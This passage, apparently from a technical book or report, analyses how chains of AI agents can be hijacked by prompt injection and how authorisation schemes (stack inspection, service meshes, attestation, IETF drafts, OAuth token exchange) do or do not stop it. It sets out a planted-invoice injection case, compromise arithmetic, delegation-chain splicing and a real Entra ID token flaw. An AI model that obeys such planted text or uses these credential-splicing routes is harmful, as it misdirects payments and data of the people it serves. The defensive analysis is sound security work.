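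Java prevents this with stack inspection. The stack is a list of procedures that have started but not finished. Each call adds an entry, and each return removes one. Before a dangerous operation, the system searches the stack from the newest entry to the oldest. In the simplest version described in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998), the system allows the operation if it first reaches trusted code that has explicitly switched on its privileges, and refuses if it first reaches untrusted code. The applet's trick fails because the applet is still on the stack when the library tries to delete the file. Wallach and Felten also gave the method a formal basis. They treated each stack entry as a party that speaks for whoever signed its code, and proved that stack inspection gives the same answers as a decision procedure in the speaks-for logic.

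Abadi and Fournet pointed out in *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003) that stack inspection protects trusted code from its callers but not from the helpers it calls. In one of their examples, a trusted program asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file. The plug-in has no right to delete anything, but it returns the name of a password file. By the time the program deletes the file, the plug-in has finished and left the stack, so stack inspection finds only trusted code and allows the deletion.

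Abadi and Fournet proposed that rights should depend on everything that has run. Each piece of code has fixed rights S, which typically depend on where it came from. The running program has current rights R. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system replaces R with R ∩ S, the rights that are in both sets. After n pieces of code have run,

R = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

R stays reduced after a procedure returns unless trusted code explicitly restores it. The system therefore blocks the deletion even though the plug-in has finished, because the plug-in had no right to delete files. Banerjee and Naumann observe that this protects callers as well as the code they call.

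The history rule applies to the version of Alice's case where the invoice agent only returns a summary and her assistant writes the payment request. The invoice agent has finished by then, so checking who is currently acting for whom would not reveal a problem. Under that rule, the assistant would have lost the right to pay when it received the summary, because the invoice agent never had that right.

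### What the history rule costs an agent

The history rule would also block Alice's genuine payments, because her agents get every account number from an outside document. An agent that read the open web would be restricted even further. Anyone can publish a web page, so the agent could do only what its owner would allow an anonymous stranger to do. A research assistant might be unable to send an email or edit a file after its first search.

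The rule can also block actions that the untrusted code did not influence. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) describes a program that calls an untrusted helper, which only prints a line of text, and then opens a file. The history rule blocks the program from opening the file, but would allow it if the two steps were swapped, even though their order has no effect on the file. The paper proposes checking only the code that influenced the action, by attaching a record of influence to each value. This is practical in a programming language, where the system can follow each value through the program. In a language model, any text in the input might influence any later word, so this more precise rule would often block the same actions as the history rule unless software outside the model kept the sources apart.

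Abadi and Fournet expected programmers to restore rights in selected places. In one pattern, which they call Accept, trusted code saves its current rights, runs the untrusted code, checks the result, and then takes back at most the rights it had before. In the plug-in example, the trusted code could check that the file is in the folder for temporary files. In Alice's case, ordinary software could check the account number against the supplier's existing record before restoring the assistant's right to pay. The programmer is responsible for the check, and a careless check reintroduces the vulnerability.

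*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. When an agent reads untrusted content, a policy engine outside the model marks the agent as contaminated. The agent may still summarise, classify and extract information, but the engine refuses high-risk actions or requires approval for them. The mark remains until the agent starts with a fresh context or an outside process clears the content, and the model cannot remove it. Alice would need the mark to travel with information from one agent to another, because extracting an account number counts as low-risk and another agent makes the payment.

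An agent can also keep its rights by never reading the untrusted text. *L3M* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. A separate program gives each report to a temporary sub-agent with no access to the network or the project's files, and asks it whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". A malicious report can still hijack the sub-agent, but it can only change which of the three words reaches the main agent.

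This works well for questions with a few possible answers. Alice's agents could not use it to learn a new account number, but they could use it to ask whether an invoice is due and then pay the account already on file. A hijacked sub-agent could cause an early or unnecessary payment to the supplier, but couldn't send money to the attacker.

### The arithmetic of longer chains

Suppose each of n agents reads outside material, and each has an independent chance p of being compromised during a task. One agent escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

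1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 2% and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. With 35 agents it passes 50%. To keep the figure for five agents below 1%, a firm would need to reduce p to about 0.2%.

A compromise somewhere in the chain does not always reach the agent that acts. Let rₖ be the chance that the kth agent in a line is acting on the attacker's instructions, and let q be the chance that an agent accepts such instructions from the agent before it. If an agent whose predecessor is sound still has its own 2% chance of being compromised, then

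rₖ₊₁ = q·rₖ + p·(1 − rₖ).

When q = 1, agents always accept one another's requests, and the fifth agent has a 9.6% chance of acting for the attacker, the same as the chance of a compromise anywhere in the chain. When q = 0.5, its chance is about 3.7%. An agent that would face a 2% risk alone can therefore take on nearly all of the risk of the agents behind it, without any change to its own model or credentials.

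The original independence assumption fails partly because agents pass text to one another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that sub-agents typically follow an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them. Once an orchestrator is compromised, the chance that its sub-agents are also compromised is therefore well above 2%.

Agents that share a model can also be compromised together. As an extreme case, suppose five agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, so that a line planted in it compromises either all of them or none. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 2%, compared with 9.6% if they were independent. The chance that all five are compromised is also 2%, compared with about three in a billion if they were independent. Sharing a model therefore makes the agents much less useful as checks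 on one another, even though it doesn't make a first compromise more likely. If a firm required two independent agents to approve each payment, it would expect both to be compromised 0.04% of the time. If the two always failed together, the figure would be 2%, and the second approval would add no protection.

An experiment in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* shows that a second agent's judgement may add little. Safin, Zisad and colleagues built a chain of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator to catch bad requests, and an executor. With authorisation checks switched on, their attack compromised the validator's judgement 100% of the time, but no unsafe action went through. A fixed rule outside the models blocked the actions because they were unauthorised. A payment to a supplier would be harder to stop this way, because Alice's payments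 agent has permission to make one.

### Authenticated actions detached from their authorisation

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They describe a "transitive delegation problem", which arises because each hop can compress, change or lose the context of a request. An orchestrator summarises the user's task and gives a sub-agent part of it. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. They call the resulting action "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization".

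Their worked example resembles the case of Sam, whose agents started a wire transfer after she asked for a summary of her mail. The context disappears when the orchestrator passes the planted request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that it was itself authorized only to read.

Surapani and colleagues say a service would need two separate records: a delegation graph, which shows who gave authority to whom, and a provenance graph, which shows where content came from and where it went. An accurate delegation graph would be enough to stop the payment in their inbox example. In Alice's case the delegation graph contains no error, and only the provenance graph would show that the account number came from a document the attacker had altered. The two cases are a useful test of any proposed defence, because a token that records every delegation perfectly could stop the inbox payment and still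 let Alice's through.

Dantuluri and Sundi's threat model has the same limit. They rightly assume that an attacker may fully control any agent's model, but Alice's payment could still satisfy all five of their goals: a hijacked agent can't exceed its delegated authority, authority only narrows at each hop, stolen credentials don't work elsewhere, operators can promptly withdraw authority, and every privileged action is traceable to a delegation chain.

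The place best able to block a request also seldom has the information needed to judge it. Surapani and colleagues compare several places to put a check. A check close to the model has access to the task and the earlier steps, but an agent may be able to bypass it. A check at the final service is hard to bypass, but it often has only the caller's credential to go on. The researchers find the same gap in the agent platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can restrict the tools or services an agent may use but don't show the final service which user's task justifies a particular call.

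A token can also outlast the user's authorisation, remaining valid after the user has finished the task or changed the instructions. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth, after several delegations.

They find that proposals for multi-hop delegation broadly agree on preserving the chain, narrowing authority at each hop, tying that authority to a task and leaving evidence for an audit. They describe this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. There is even less evidence that such controls work from end to end. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built for one person that come to affect others, found no demonstrated response that reliably keeps invalid authorisation or false evidence from reaching a consequential action.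 It covers cases in which poisoned evidence ended up in a committed transaction.

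## What service meshes teach about authenticated but compromised senders

Large banks and websites often run on hundreds of small programs, or microservices, that call one another over a network. One service might store customers' addresses while another works out tax. A service mesh is software that manages these calls. Each service usually has its own proxy, a program on the same machine that handles its network traffic. The proxies encrypt the traffic, authenticate callers and enforce rules on which service may call which.

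Engineers who run service meshes have to plan for an attacker taking over a service that has valid credentials. Suppose Alice's firm had automated its accounts before language models existed, with an invoice service that reads the account number from a fixed field in each electronic invoice and a payments service that calls the bank. If an intruder takes over the invoice service through a bug, the payments service receives a false request from a genuine sender, just as the payments agent does in Alice's chain.

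### A mutual TLS connection

The invoice service sends its request unencrypted to its own proxy, which opens a mutual TLS connection to the payments service's proxy. Ordinary TLS, which browsers use, normally authenticates only the website. In mutual TLS, both ends prove their identities:

1. The proxies exchange temporary public keys and derive a shared secret from them.
2. The payments proxy sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far.
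3. The invoice proxy checks the certificate and signature, then sends its own certificate and signs the record in the same way.
4. Both proxies encrypt all further traffic with keys derived from the shared secret.

The signatures show that each proxy controls its private key at that moment. An attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier connection, because every connection uses new temporary keys.

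The payments proxy then checks the call against its rules. Under default denial, it refuses any call that no rule permits. Ten services have 90 possible caller-receiver pairs (10 × 9), so a firm that needs only 12 of them can block the other 78.

### How SPIRE issues an identity

These rules are useful only if the certificate belongs to the invoice service. SPIRE is open-source software that issues certificates under the SPIFFE framework. A central SPIRE server signs them, and each machine runs a helper program that deals with the services there. SPIRE's documentation calls this helper an agent, but it doesn't use a language model.

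Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives the example of a payments service in Amazon's cloud. An administrator registers an identity for the service and sets four conditions. The machine must belong to a particular security group, and the service must run in a part of the cluster named "payments", under a particular system account, from a particular software image. SPIRE then works as follows:

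1. When the machine starts, the helper gets a document from Amazon that identifies the machine and sends it to the server.
2. The server verifies the document and looks up the machine's security group. It sends the helper a list of the identities that may run there, with their conditions.
3. The payments service starts and requests an identity over a local connection. It needs no password and doesn't have to know its own name.
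4. The helper finds out from the operating system which process made the request, and collects that process's account, image and other properties.
5. If the properties match the conditions, the helper generates a key pair, gets the server to sign a certificate for it, and gives both to the service.

According to Unit 42, when the service later opens a connection, the receiver checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that it hasn't expired, and that the name in it is one the receiver expects. Certificates last an hour by default, and SPIRE renews them automatically. Vega notes that SPIFFE and SPIRE cover only authentication, so the firm needs other software to decide what each identity may do.

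The helper never relies on a service's description of itself. The SPIFFE project's book *Solving the bottom turtle* says that a property is inherently insecure as evidence of identity if the service can alter it. The same principle applies to a hijacked agent's statements about its task, such as a false claim that Alice approved the payment.

### A compromised service behind a working proxy

When an intruder takes control of the invoice service, the service's proxy keeps working normally. It receives the intruder's requests over the same local connection as genuine ones and sends them through the authenticated channel. If the mesh also signs individual requests, the intruder's requests get valid signatures. The intruder doesn't need to steal the private key or even know where it is.

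Short-lived certificates don't remove an intruder who controls the service. A copied key works for at most an hour, but SPIRE still recognises the compromised service as the same program and renews its certificate about 720 times in 30 days.

SPIFFE's threat model assumes that attackers have already compromised the services. Its main concern is how many other identities they can then obtain.

| What the attacker controls | Identities the attacker can use |
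|---|---|
| One service | That service's own identity |
| The helper on one machine | The identities registered to run on that machine |
| The SPIRE server | Any identity in the server's trust domain, usually one organisation or department |

SPIRE limits the damage at each level. The helpers have no connections to one another, so an attacker can't easily move between them. Keys from another organisation's server are valid only for that organisation's identities.

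Unit 42 tested the case in the second row of the table. It found that an attacker with administrator rights on a machine could disguise one process as another and get the helper to give the disguised process the other's certificate. The group has not seen anyone use this technique outside its research, and an attacker with that much access is already a very serious problem. Unit 42 advises treating a compromised machine as a compromise of every identity registered there. A firm that runs its invoice agent and payments agent on one machine therefore gets less protection from their separate certificates than it might expect.

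The attacker in Alice's chain needs only what the first row describes. The attacker doesn't even have to control the program, because the planted line gets the invoice agent to make the false request itself.

SPIRE's design follows the zero-trust approach, which treats the network as hostile. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) says a system should not trust a user or device merely because of its location on the network. It calls for authentication and authorisation before each session with a resource. NIST's SP 800-204 series applies similar ideas to microservices and covers service meshes.

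The approach is a response to lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised system to others. On an older office network, an intruder in the invoice service might be able to connect to the payroll database because both were behind the same firewall. In a mesh that denies connections by default, that connection fails. Cilium, a networking system for software clusters, has a threat model for an attacker who takes over a service without special privileges, and the model lists features that can limit the scope of the attack.

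Authorising every request still allows requests of a permitted kind, so the intruder can submit payments, since that is the invoice service's job. A more detailed rule could let the service submit payments but not add new payees. If the payments service pays only registered payees, the intruder can then send money to the wrong supplier or at the wrong time, but not to a new account. This works because paying and adding a payee are separate operations that a proxy can distinguish.

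### A separate credential for the user

A rule that lets the invoice service call the payments service doesn't specify whose money the payments service may move. If that rule is the only check, an intruder in the invoice service can request payments for any customer at any time.

*BeyondProd* (2019), Google's account of how it secures its own services, describes a remedy in which a central service authenticates the user and issues a signed ticket that identifies them. Services pass this ticket along with their calls, separately from their own credentials. A service that holds personal data can then require both an approved caller and a ticket for the person concerned. If 50 of a firm's 10,000 customers use the invoice service during an intrusion, the intruder can act only for those 50.

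The ticket lets the receiving service tell whose authority applies to a request, which is some of what Hardy's compiler lacked. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same separation for AI agents. The access token names the agent in one field and the user in another, and the service must consider both.

This would stop the invoice agent from spending another customer's money, but it would not protect Alice. She started the task, so a ticket with her name on it would be genuine, but it would not show that she had asked for this payment.

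### Attestation of unchanged code

SPIRE learns about a program from the machine's operating system, which an attacker with administrator rights can deceive. Hardware can provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose memory is protected even from the machine's operating system and administrator. When software loads into it, the hardware computes a digest

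m = H(code),

where H is a function that produces a different fingerprint if anyone changes the code. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs m together with that number. The verifier checks the signature and compares m with the digest of the approved software. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old result.

Attestation of this kind could cover more of an AI agent than its program. Write the agent's output as

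y = f(W, S, x),

where f is the program, W the model's weights, S its standing instructions, and x everything it reads during the task. A firm could measure the first three together and compute H(f, W, S). The check would then fail if somebody substituted a different model or edited the standing instructions, either of which an ordinary check of the software image might miss. But the planted line is in x, which arrives after the measurement. The hijacked agent runs exactly the approved code, weights and instructions, so it passes.

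Measuring conventional software when it loads also fails to detect an intruder who exploits a bug in it while it is running. A programmer can fix that bug, but an agent may have no bug to fix, because it can be working as designed when the planted line redirects it.

Checking more often doesn't catch a hijacked agent. Yaron Sheffer, who reviewed the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, suggested that each message might carry a fresh attestation. This could reveal that someone had replaced the program after it got its certificate, but a hijacked agent would produce a correct attestation every time.

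A firm could also include x in the measurement, but the verifier would have no approved value to compare it with, because each invoice is new. An investigator could still use the digest later to identify which document the agent had read.

Attestation would be more useful for the conventional software around the model, such as a small program that checks account numbers against the supplier's record. The program's behaviour depends on its code and that record, so evidence that the right code is running makes its behaviour much easier to predict. The payments agent could then trust the program's approval more than the invoice agent's.

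### The IETF's draft for AI agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, reached version 03 in July 2026. By September, the IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

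Version 03 treats an agent as a workload, or running program, and applies existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth rather than introducing a new protocol. Each agent gets its own identifier and short-lived credentials. The draft also describes ways for an agent to sign its requests. In one method, the signature covers the type of request and a digest of its contents, so the receiver can detect a change even if the request has passed through several proxies.

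The draft forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. Version 03 added this rule, according to the document's history. Sheffer had asked for it in June, arguing that the model is the part of the agent most vulnerable to injection.

The rule prevents theft of the credentials but not their misuse. When the hijacked model requests a payment, the surrounding program attaches the credential and sends the request, much as a proxy does for a compromised service. Bu (2026), in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, proposed a stronger version where a separate component holds the credentials, receives only restricted requests from the model, and can reject them under its own policy. A policy that allows payments only to accounts on file would block the false payment, but one that allows payments to suppliers would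 let it through.

The draft leaves the choice of such a policy to others. It calls the agent's task its "mission" and says people usually express it in ordinary language. A planning step is meant to turn the mission into permissions before the agent requests access, but the draft doesn't cover how. It also doesn't specify a format for access policies, on the grounds that they vary between organisations. Sheffer objected that agents from different organisations might need a common policy format to work together.

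Security depends partly on when Alice's assistant works out the necessary permissions. If it does so before anyone opens the invoice, the planted line can't influence them, but the assistant doesn't yet know the account number. If it does so after reading the invoice, the attacker may be able to influence the permissions as well as the payment.

The draft barely covers hijacked agents. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found its security sections still marked as unfinished. Version 03 fills in the main section, but mostly refers readers to the security advice for the standards the draft uses. The main section doesn't discuss prompt injection or an agent that misuses valid credentials. Elsewhere, the draft recommends monitoring for confused deputies and unexpected sequences of actions.

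The draft also requires an audit log that records the agent, the user, the action and the authorisation decision, among other things. The required fields don't include the documents the agent read, so the log of Alice's payment could be complete and accurate without showing where the account number came from. The draft does recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of calls, which would at least let an investigator trace the payment back to the invoice agent.

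IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the draft's writers, argues that agent identity has "an assembly gap" and not a standards gap, because the necessary parts already exist. This is largely right about identifying agents and giving them credentials, but less convincing about intent, because none of the standards the draft combines can turn Alice's request into a rule that excludes the attacker's account.

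Some engineers also dispute that agents are workloads. Minutes of an IETF WIMSE meeting in July 2026 record broad support for the draft, but one participant said it conflated definitions and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The IETF's architecture draft defines a workload as "software executing for a specific purpose". A planted instruction can change an agent's purpose while its software, and so its identity, stays the same.

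The model also fits some agents better than others. Sheffer pointed out that a firm can check and manage programs it runs itself, but may not be able to do so for agents it rents from a vendor. Reece (2026) adds in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that engineers designed the existing mechanisms for a single trust domain and a few hops. Many of the agent chains people want to build exceed both limits.

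### Calls that nobody can list in advance

Short-lived keys are as useful for agents as for other programs, because a stolen key expires on schedule either way. Default denial and segmentation, which divides a system into parts with few permitted connections, also help, because a hijacked invoice agent with no route to the payroll system can't send it instructions. But a proxy can't apply different rules to agents that share an identity, as sub-agents often do. A speaker at the July WIMSE meeting described systems in which sub-agents use the orchestrator's credentials, so every request appears to come from the orchestrator.

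Segmentation also protects agents less well than conventional services, because a hijacked agent can take over another by sending it instructions over a permitted connection. An intruder in a conventional service can send false requests to the next service, but usually needs another bug to take it over. If the chance of finding a usable bug is 5% at each hop, the chance of taking over a service two hops away is 0.25%. If agents accept a hijacked peer's instructions 90% of the time, the chance of taking over an agent two hops away is 81%. A firm that segments its agents should therefore count the agents an instruction could reach through intermediaries, as well as those the first agent may contact directly. If the invoice agent may call two agents and each of those may call two others, a single planted instruction could reach six other agents.

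Rules for a mesh are easiest to write when developers know in advance which calls each service will make. The conventional invoice service always makes the same few calls, so its owners can permit those and treat anything else as suspicious. An agent, however, chooses its calls as it works. Suppose an assistant has twelve tools, each task needs three of them, and every tool is needed for some task. A fixed list has to permit all twelve, which is nine more than any one task needs. Narrower permissions would have to change with the task, and the IETF draft doesn't explain how to produce them.

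Even a perfect list of calls would not catch the false payment to Alice's supplier. Her agents make the same calls in the same order as they would for a genuine invoice, and only the account number differs. If agents send their requests as free text, a proxy may not be able to distinguish paying an existing payee from adding a new one, since both requests arrive as messages to the payments agent.

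The firm could restore that distinction by replacing the payments agent with a conventional service. The service would accept a supplier reference, an invoice number and an amount, but no account number, which it would look up in the firm's records. A second service would handle changes to those records, and default denial would block the invoice agent from calling it. The planted line could still cause a payment that was too large or too early, but the invoice agent could not supply the attacker's account. The drawback is that someone would have to register new suppliers and genuine changes of bank by another route.

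## Tokens that record a chain of delegation, and how the record can be false

The bank in Alice's chain can check the payments agent's certificate, but the certificate doesn't show whose payment this is or which other agents handled the request. An access token can carry that information, depending on how the issuer writes it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two options. Most of the newer proposals for agents extend this IETF standard.

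Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only Alice, so the bank can't distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the token names both, so the bank knows an agent is acting for her. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, impersonation resembles "the payments agent speaks for Alice", and delegation resembles "the payments agent for Alice".

If the payments agent makes a false payment with an impersonation token, the bank's log attributes the payment to Alice, and the bank can't block the agent without also blocking her. A delegation token lets the bank block the agent and continue to serve Alice. The issuer's policy determines which kind of token an agent gets.

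### How an agent exchanges one token for another

The payments agent shouldn't forward the token it receives from the invoice agent, because that token is meant for the payments agent and not for the bank. Under RFC 8693, it exchanges the token for a new one:

1. The invoice agent calls the payments agent and presents a token that names Alice, with the invoice agent acting for her.
2. The payments agent sends this to the issuer as the subject token, which identifies the person the work is for. It also sends an actor token, which identifies the payments agent itself, and asks for a token that the bank will accept.
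3. The issuer validates both tokens and decides whether the payments agent may act for Alice at the bank.
4. The issuer signs a new token. It takes Alice's name and the earlier history from the subject token, and the new actor's name from the actor token.

Jones and colleagues require the issuer to validate both tokens, but they leave the details and the policy to whoever runs the issuer. In Alice's case, the new token might contain these fields:

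```
{
  "iss": "firm-token-issuer",
  "aud": "bank",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "assistant"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first five fields give the issuer, the service the token is for, its expiry time in seconds since 1970, the person, and the permitted action. The outer "act" field names the current actor, the payments agent. Each earlier actor appears one level deeper, so the history runs from the most recent agent back to Alice's assistant.

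The issuer's signature covers the whole token, so the payments agent can't delete the invoice agent from it. But the nested entries have no signatures of their own. They also have no times or scopes, because Jones and colleagues intend the "act" field only for details that identify the actor. The bank can therefore learn that the invoice agent took part, but not when or with what authority.

The supplier's account number isn't in the token either, because it is sent in the payment request. The token for the false payment would therefore look the same as the token for a genuine one. Some other kinds of token, covered in a later section, do include the details of an action.

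Jones and colleagues also require the bank to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the history are "informational only". Suppose the firm learns that somebody hijacked the invoice agent. A bank that follows the standard can't refuse a payment merely because the token lists the invoice agent as an earlier actor. The firm would have to act at the issuer, which could refuse to exchange any token that names the invoice agent as the current actor. The logic of Abadi and colleagues would allow the bank to refuse the payment.

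### Splicing two chains together

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya warned the IETF's OAuth mailing list that a compromised agent could get an honest issuer to sign a false history. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) gives an example with two genuine chains. In one, Alice delegates to agent X, which delegates to agent Y, and in the other, Bob delegates to agent M, which delegates to agent N.

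X is compromised and has obtained N's credential. It sends the issuer Alice's token as the subject token and N's credential as the actor token. Both tokens are valid, and RFC 8693 doesn't require the issuer to check that they come from the same chain. The issuer therefore signs a token recording that Alice delegated to X and X delegated to N, although N has only worked for Bob.

One of Chhaya's scenarios applies this to a hospital where an oncologist uses an agent that summarises clinical notes and a radiologist uses one that writes reports on scans. A spliced token could give the radiology agent access to the oncologist's patient records. Nothing obvious would cause the hospital's records system to refuse access, because the doctor and both agents are real and the issuer's signature is valid.

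The example output doesn't quite follow from Chhaya's stated inputs. If X submits the token Alice originally gave it, the issuer would record only N as an actor, because that token contains no earlier actors. X appears in the result only if it submits the token from its own first exchange, which already names X as an actor. X has access to both tokens, so the attack still works with this correction. Submitting Alice's original token may even be worse for an investigator, because the resulting token would show Alice delegating directly to N, with no sign of the compromised agent.

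Chhaya expects defenders of the standard to reply that earlier actors are only informational, and answers that auditors and fraud-detection systems will rely on them anyway. A stronger answer is that the splice also changes the current actor, which the standard requires a service to take into account. N is now the outermost entry, so a service that follows the standard could still give X access that only N should have.

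Chhaya argues from the text of the standard, and the write-up reports no test against a real issuer. Some issuers may already have policies that would block the exchange.

### Where the second credential comes from

The attack depends on X having a credential that names N. X might find one in a shared log or cache. Chhaya describes an easier route in which X authenticates itself to an issuer, but this would produce a credential naming X. To get one naming N from the issuer, X needs N's secrets or N's help.

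Binding N's credential to N's private key, as in proof of possession, blocks the first route, but only if the issuer requires the proof during the exchange. RFC 8693 leaves that choice to each deployment. An issuer could also require that the agent making the request be the one named in the actor token.

The new token needs the same protection. McGuinness points out in *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* that the actor's name is "just a string". If the new token is a bearer token, X can present it and appear to be N.

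Key binding doesn't help if N cooperates, because N can supply the signature. N might cooperate because its operator is dishonest or because a planted instruction persuaded it to. The recorded history is then arguably true, since X did pass Alice's authority to N and N did accept it. But nobody entitled to decide had given permission for N to work for Alice. Stronger credentials can't supply that permission, so the issuer also needs a rule about which agents may receive Alice's authority.

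### How members of the working group replied

Individual members replied to Chhaya's discussion on the mailing list (2026), but the working group made no decision. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who works on a draft for agents that act on behalf of users, agreed that the standard had a "structural blind spot". Dissanayaka was already considering a rule that the subject token's audience (the party it is intended for) must match the agent named in the actor token. Under this rule, if Alice's token is intended for X, the issuer would refuse to combine it with N's credential.

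Chhaya supported this rule but identified a way around it. X could first ask the issuer for a new token intended for N, then use it in the exchange, so the issuer also has to decide whether X may delegate to N. The rule is also hard to apply in practice. One agent may run as dozens of copies, each with its own identifier, so a simple comparison of names would fail, and some tokens list several audiences or none.

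Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that accepting or refusing an exchange is a risk decision for the issuer. Agents often choose their partners as they work, so the issuer can't know the whole chain in advance. Lombardo doubted that one rule could suit every deployment. Lombardo supported more security guidance but not more mandatory requirements, and thought a standard for chains of actors should be a separate document.

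Chhaya largely accepted this and narrowed the request to "Just name the attacks". To Chhaya's knowledge, no mainstream issuer checked the integrity of delegation chains, because nobody had told implementers to look for the problem. Lombardo is probably right that a single rule would be too rigid. But an issuer needs information to assess the risk, and RFC 8693 has no field that identifies which chain a token belongs to.

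### A failure to check actor tokens at Microsoft

Chhaya's original message cited a real vulnerability, CVE-2025-55241, as a precedent. It affected Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which keeps each customer's accounts in a separate tenant. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher who found the vulnerability explains how an attacker could have taken control of almost any tenant.

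Exchange, Microsoft's email service, could get an "Actor token", signed by Entra ID, that let it act for any user in a tenant. Exchange placed this token inside a second, unsigned token that named the user. The Azure AD Graph API, an older service for managing accounts, accepted the pair without checking that both tokens belonged to the same tenant.

The researcher obtained an Actor token in their own test tenant and wrote a different tenant's identifier in the unsigned part, and the service accepted it. The attack also needed a user's internal number, but Microsoft assigned these in sequence, so an attacker could guess one within minutes or hours. The attacker could then look up an administrator and act as that person. An Actor token worked for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it.

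MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10. The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign in its internal telemetry that anyone had exploited it.

The logs could also be misleading. Issuing an Actor token left no log entry, and reading data through the old service left none in the victim's tenant. Changes usually appeared in the audit log, but under the administrator's account name and Exchange's display name, an odd combination that defenders could search for.

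At Microsoft, the part naming the user had no signature, and the service receiving the tokens skipped a check. In chain splicing, by contrast, the issuer makes the mistake before the tokens reach the receiving service. Every token has a valid signature, and the service can do everything the standard requires and still accept a false record.

Lombardo argued that enforcing a signature would have prevented the Microsoft flaw, and Chhaya conceded that the parallel was weaker than first presented. Chhaya may have conceded slightly too much. A signature from Exchange might not have been enough, because the attacker could hold a valid credential for Exchange in their own tenant. The missing tenant check would have stopped the attack. It resembles the check needed against splicing, since both test whether the actor's credential belongs with this particular user.

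### Limiting who may act next

RFC 8693 already partly addresses this with "may_act", an optional field in the subject token that lists who may act for the person the token names. If the token Alice gives X lists only Y in this field, an issuer that enforces the field will refuse to add N. The original issuer signs the field with the rest of the token, so X can't alter it.

This works well for Alice's firm, where the same agents handle every invoice. It works less well when an agent finds its partners during the task. Dissanayaka objected that listing every possible partner in advance would make tokens very large and require the user or the issuer to predict the whole chain.

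Dissanayaka proposes instead that the agent return to the issuer whenever it needs a new partner. The issuer could then check the partner against a policy or ask the user for approval. Chhaya noted that every hop would then need another call to the issuer, and that an issuer outage would stop all delegation between agents.

### Signed evidence for each hop

Several proposals, all Internet-Drafts, add evidence that a service can check for itself. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

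*OAuth Actor Receipts* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that whichever issuer adds a hop should also sign a receipt for it. Receipts are most useful when a chain crosses organisations. The firm's issuer may record the first few agents, while an issuer at the bank signs the final token. Without receipts, the bank depends on its own issuer to have copied the earlier names correctly. A later issuer could not invent a receipt for a hop at Alice's firm, because it lacks the first issuer's private key. But receipts alone wouldn't stop a splice. X deceives the issuer that adds N to the chain, so that issuer would sign a receipt for the false hop as well.

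Signatures from the agents give more protection. *OAuth Actor Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) describes proofs that agents sign and a service checks against their public keys. The proofs form a hash chain, in which each proof depends on a digest of the one before it, so changing an early proof breaks the later links. X could not produce N's proof from a copied credential. However, the service needs a trustworthy source for every agent's public key, which is harder to arrange when the agents belong to other organisations.

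*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles that deployments can choose from. The profiles differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether the agents sign their own steps. Partial disclosure is useful to a firm that doesn't want its bank to know which agents it uses. Chhaya had warned that under RFC 8693 nobody can distinguish an entry removed for privacy from a gap left by an attacker.

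*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate field with one record per hop. Each record names the agent that delegates, the agent that receives the authority, and the time. It can also include the permitted scope, a more detailed policy and a plain-language summary of the task. The issuer must sign every record. The delegating agent should sign too, so that a compromised issuer can't invent a delegation and the agent can't later deny one it made.

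The receiving agent doesn't sign the record. In a splice, the compromised X would sign as the delegating agent, and its signature doesn't show that the receiving agent was involved. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues require the service to check that whoever presents the token is the latest recipient named in it. X then can't use a token that names N as the latest recipient unless it can also authenticate as N.

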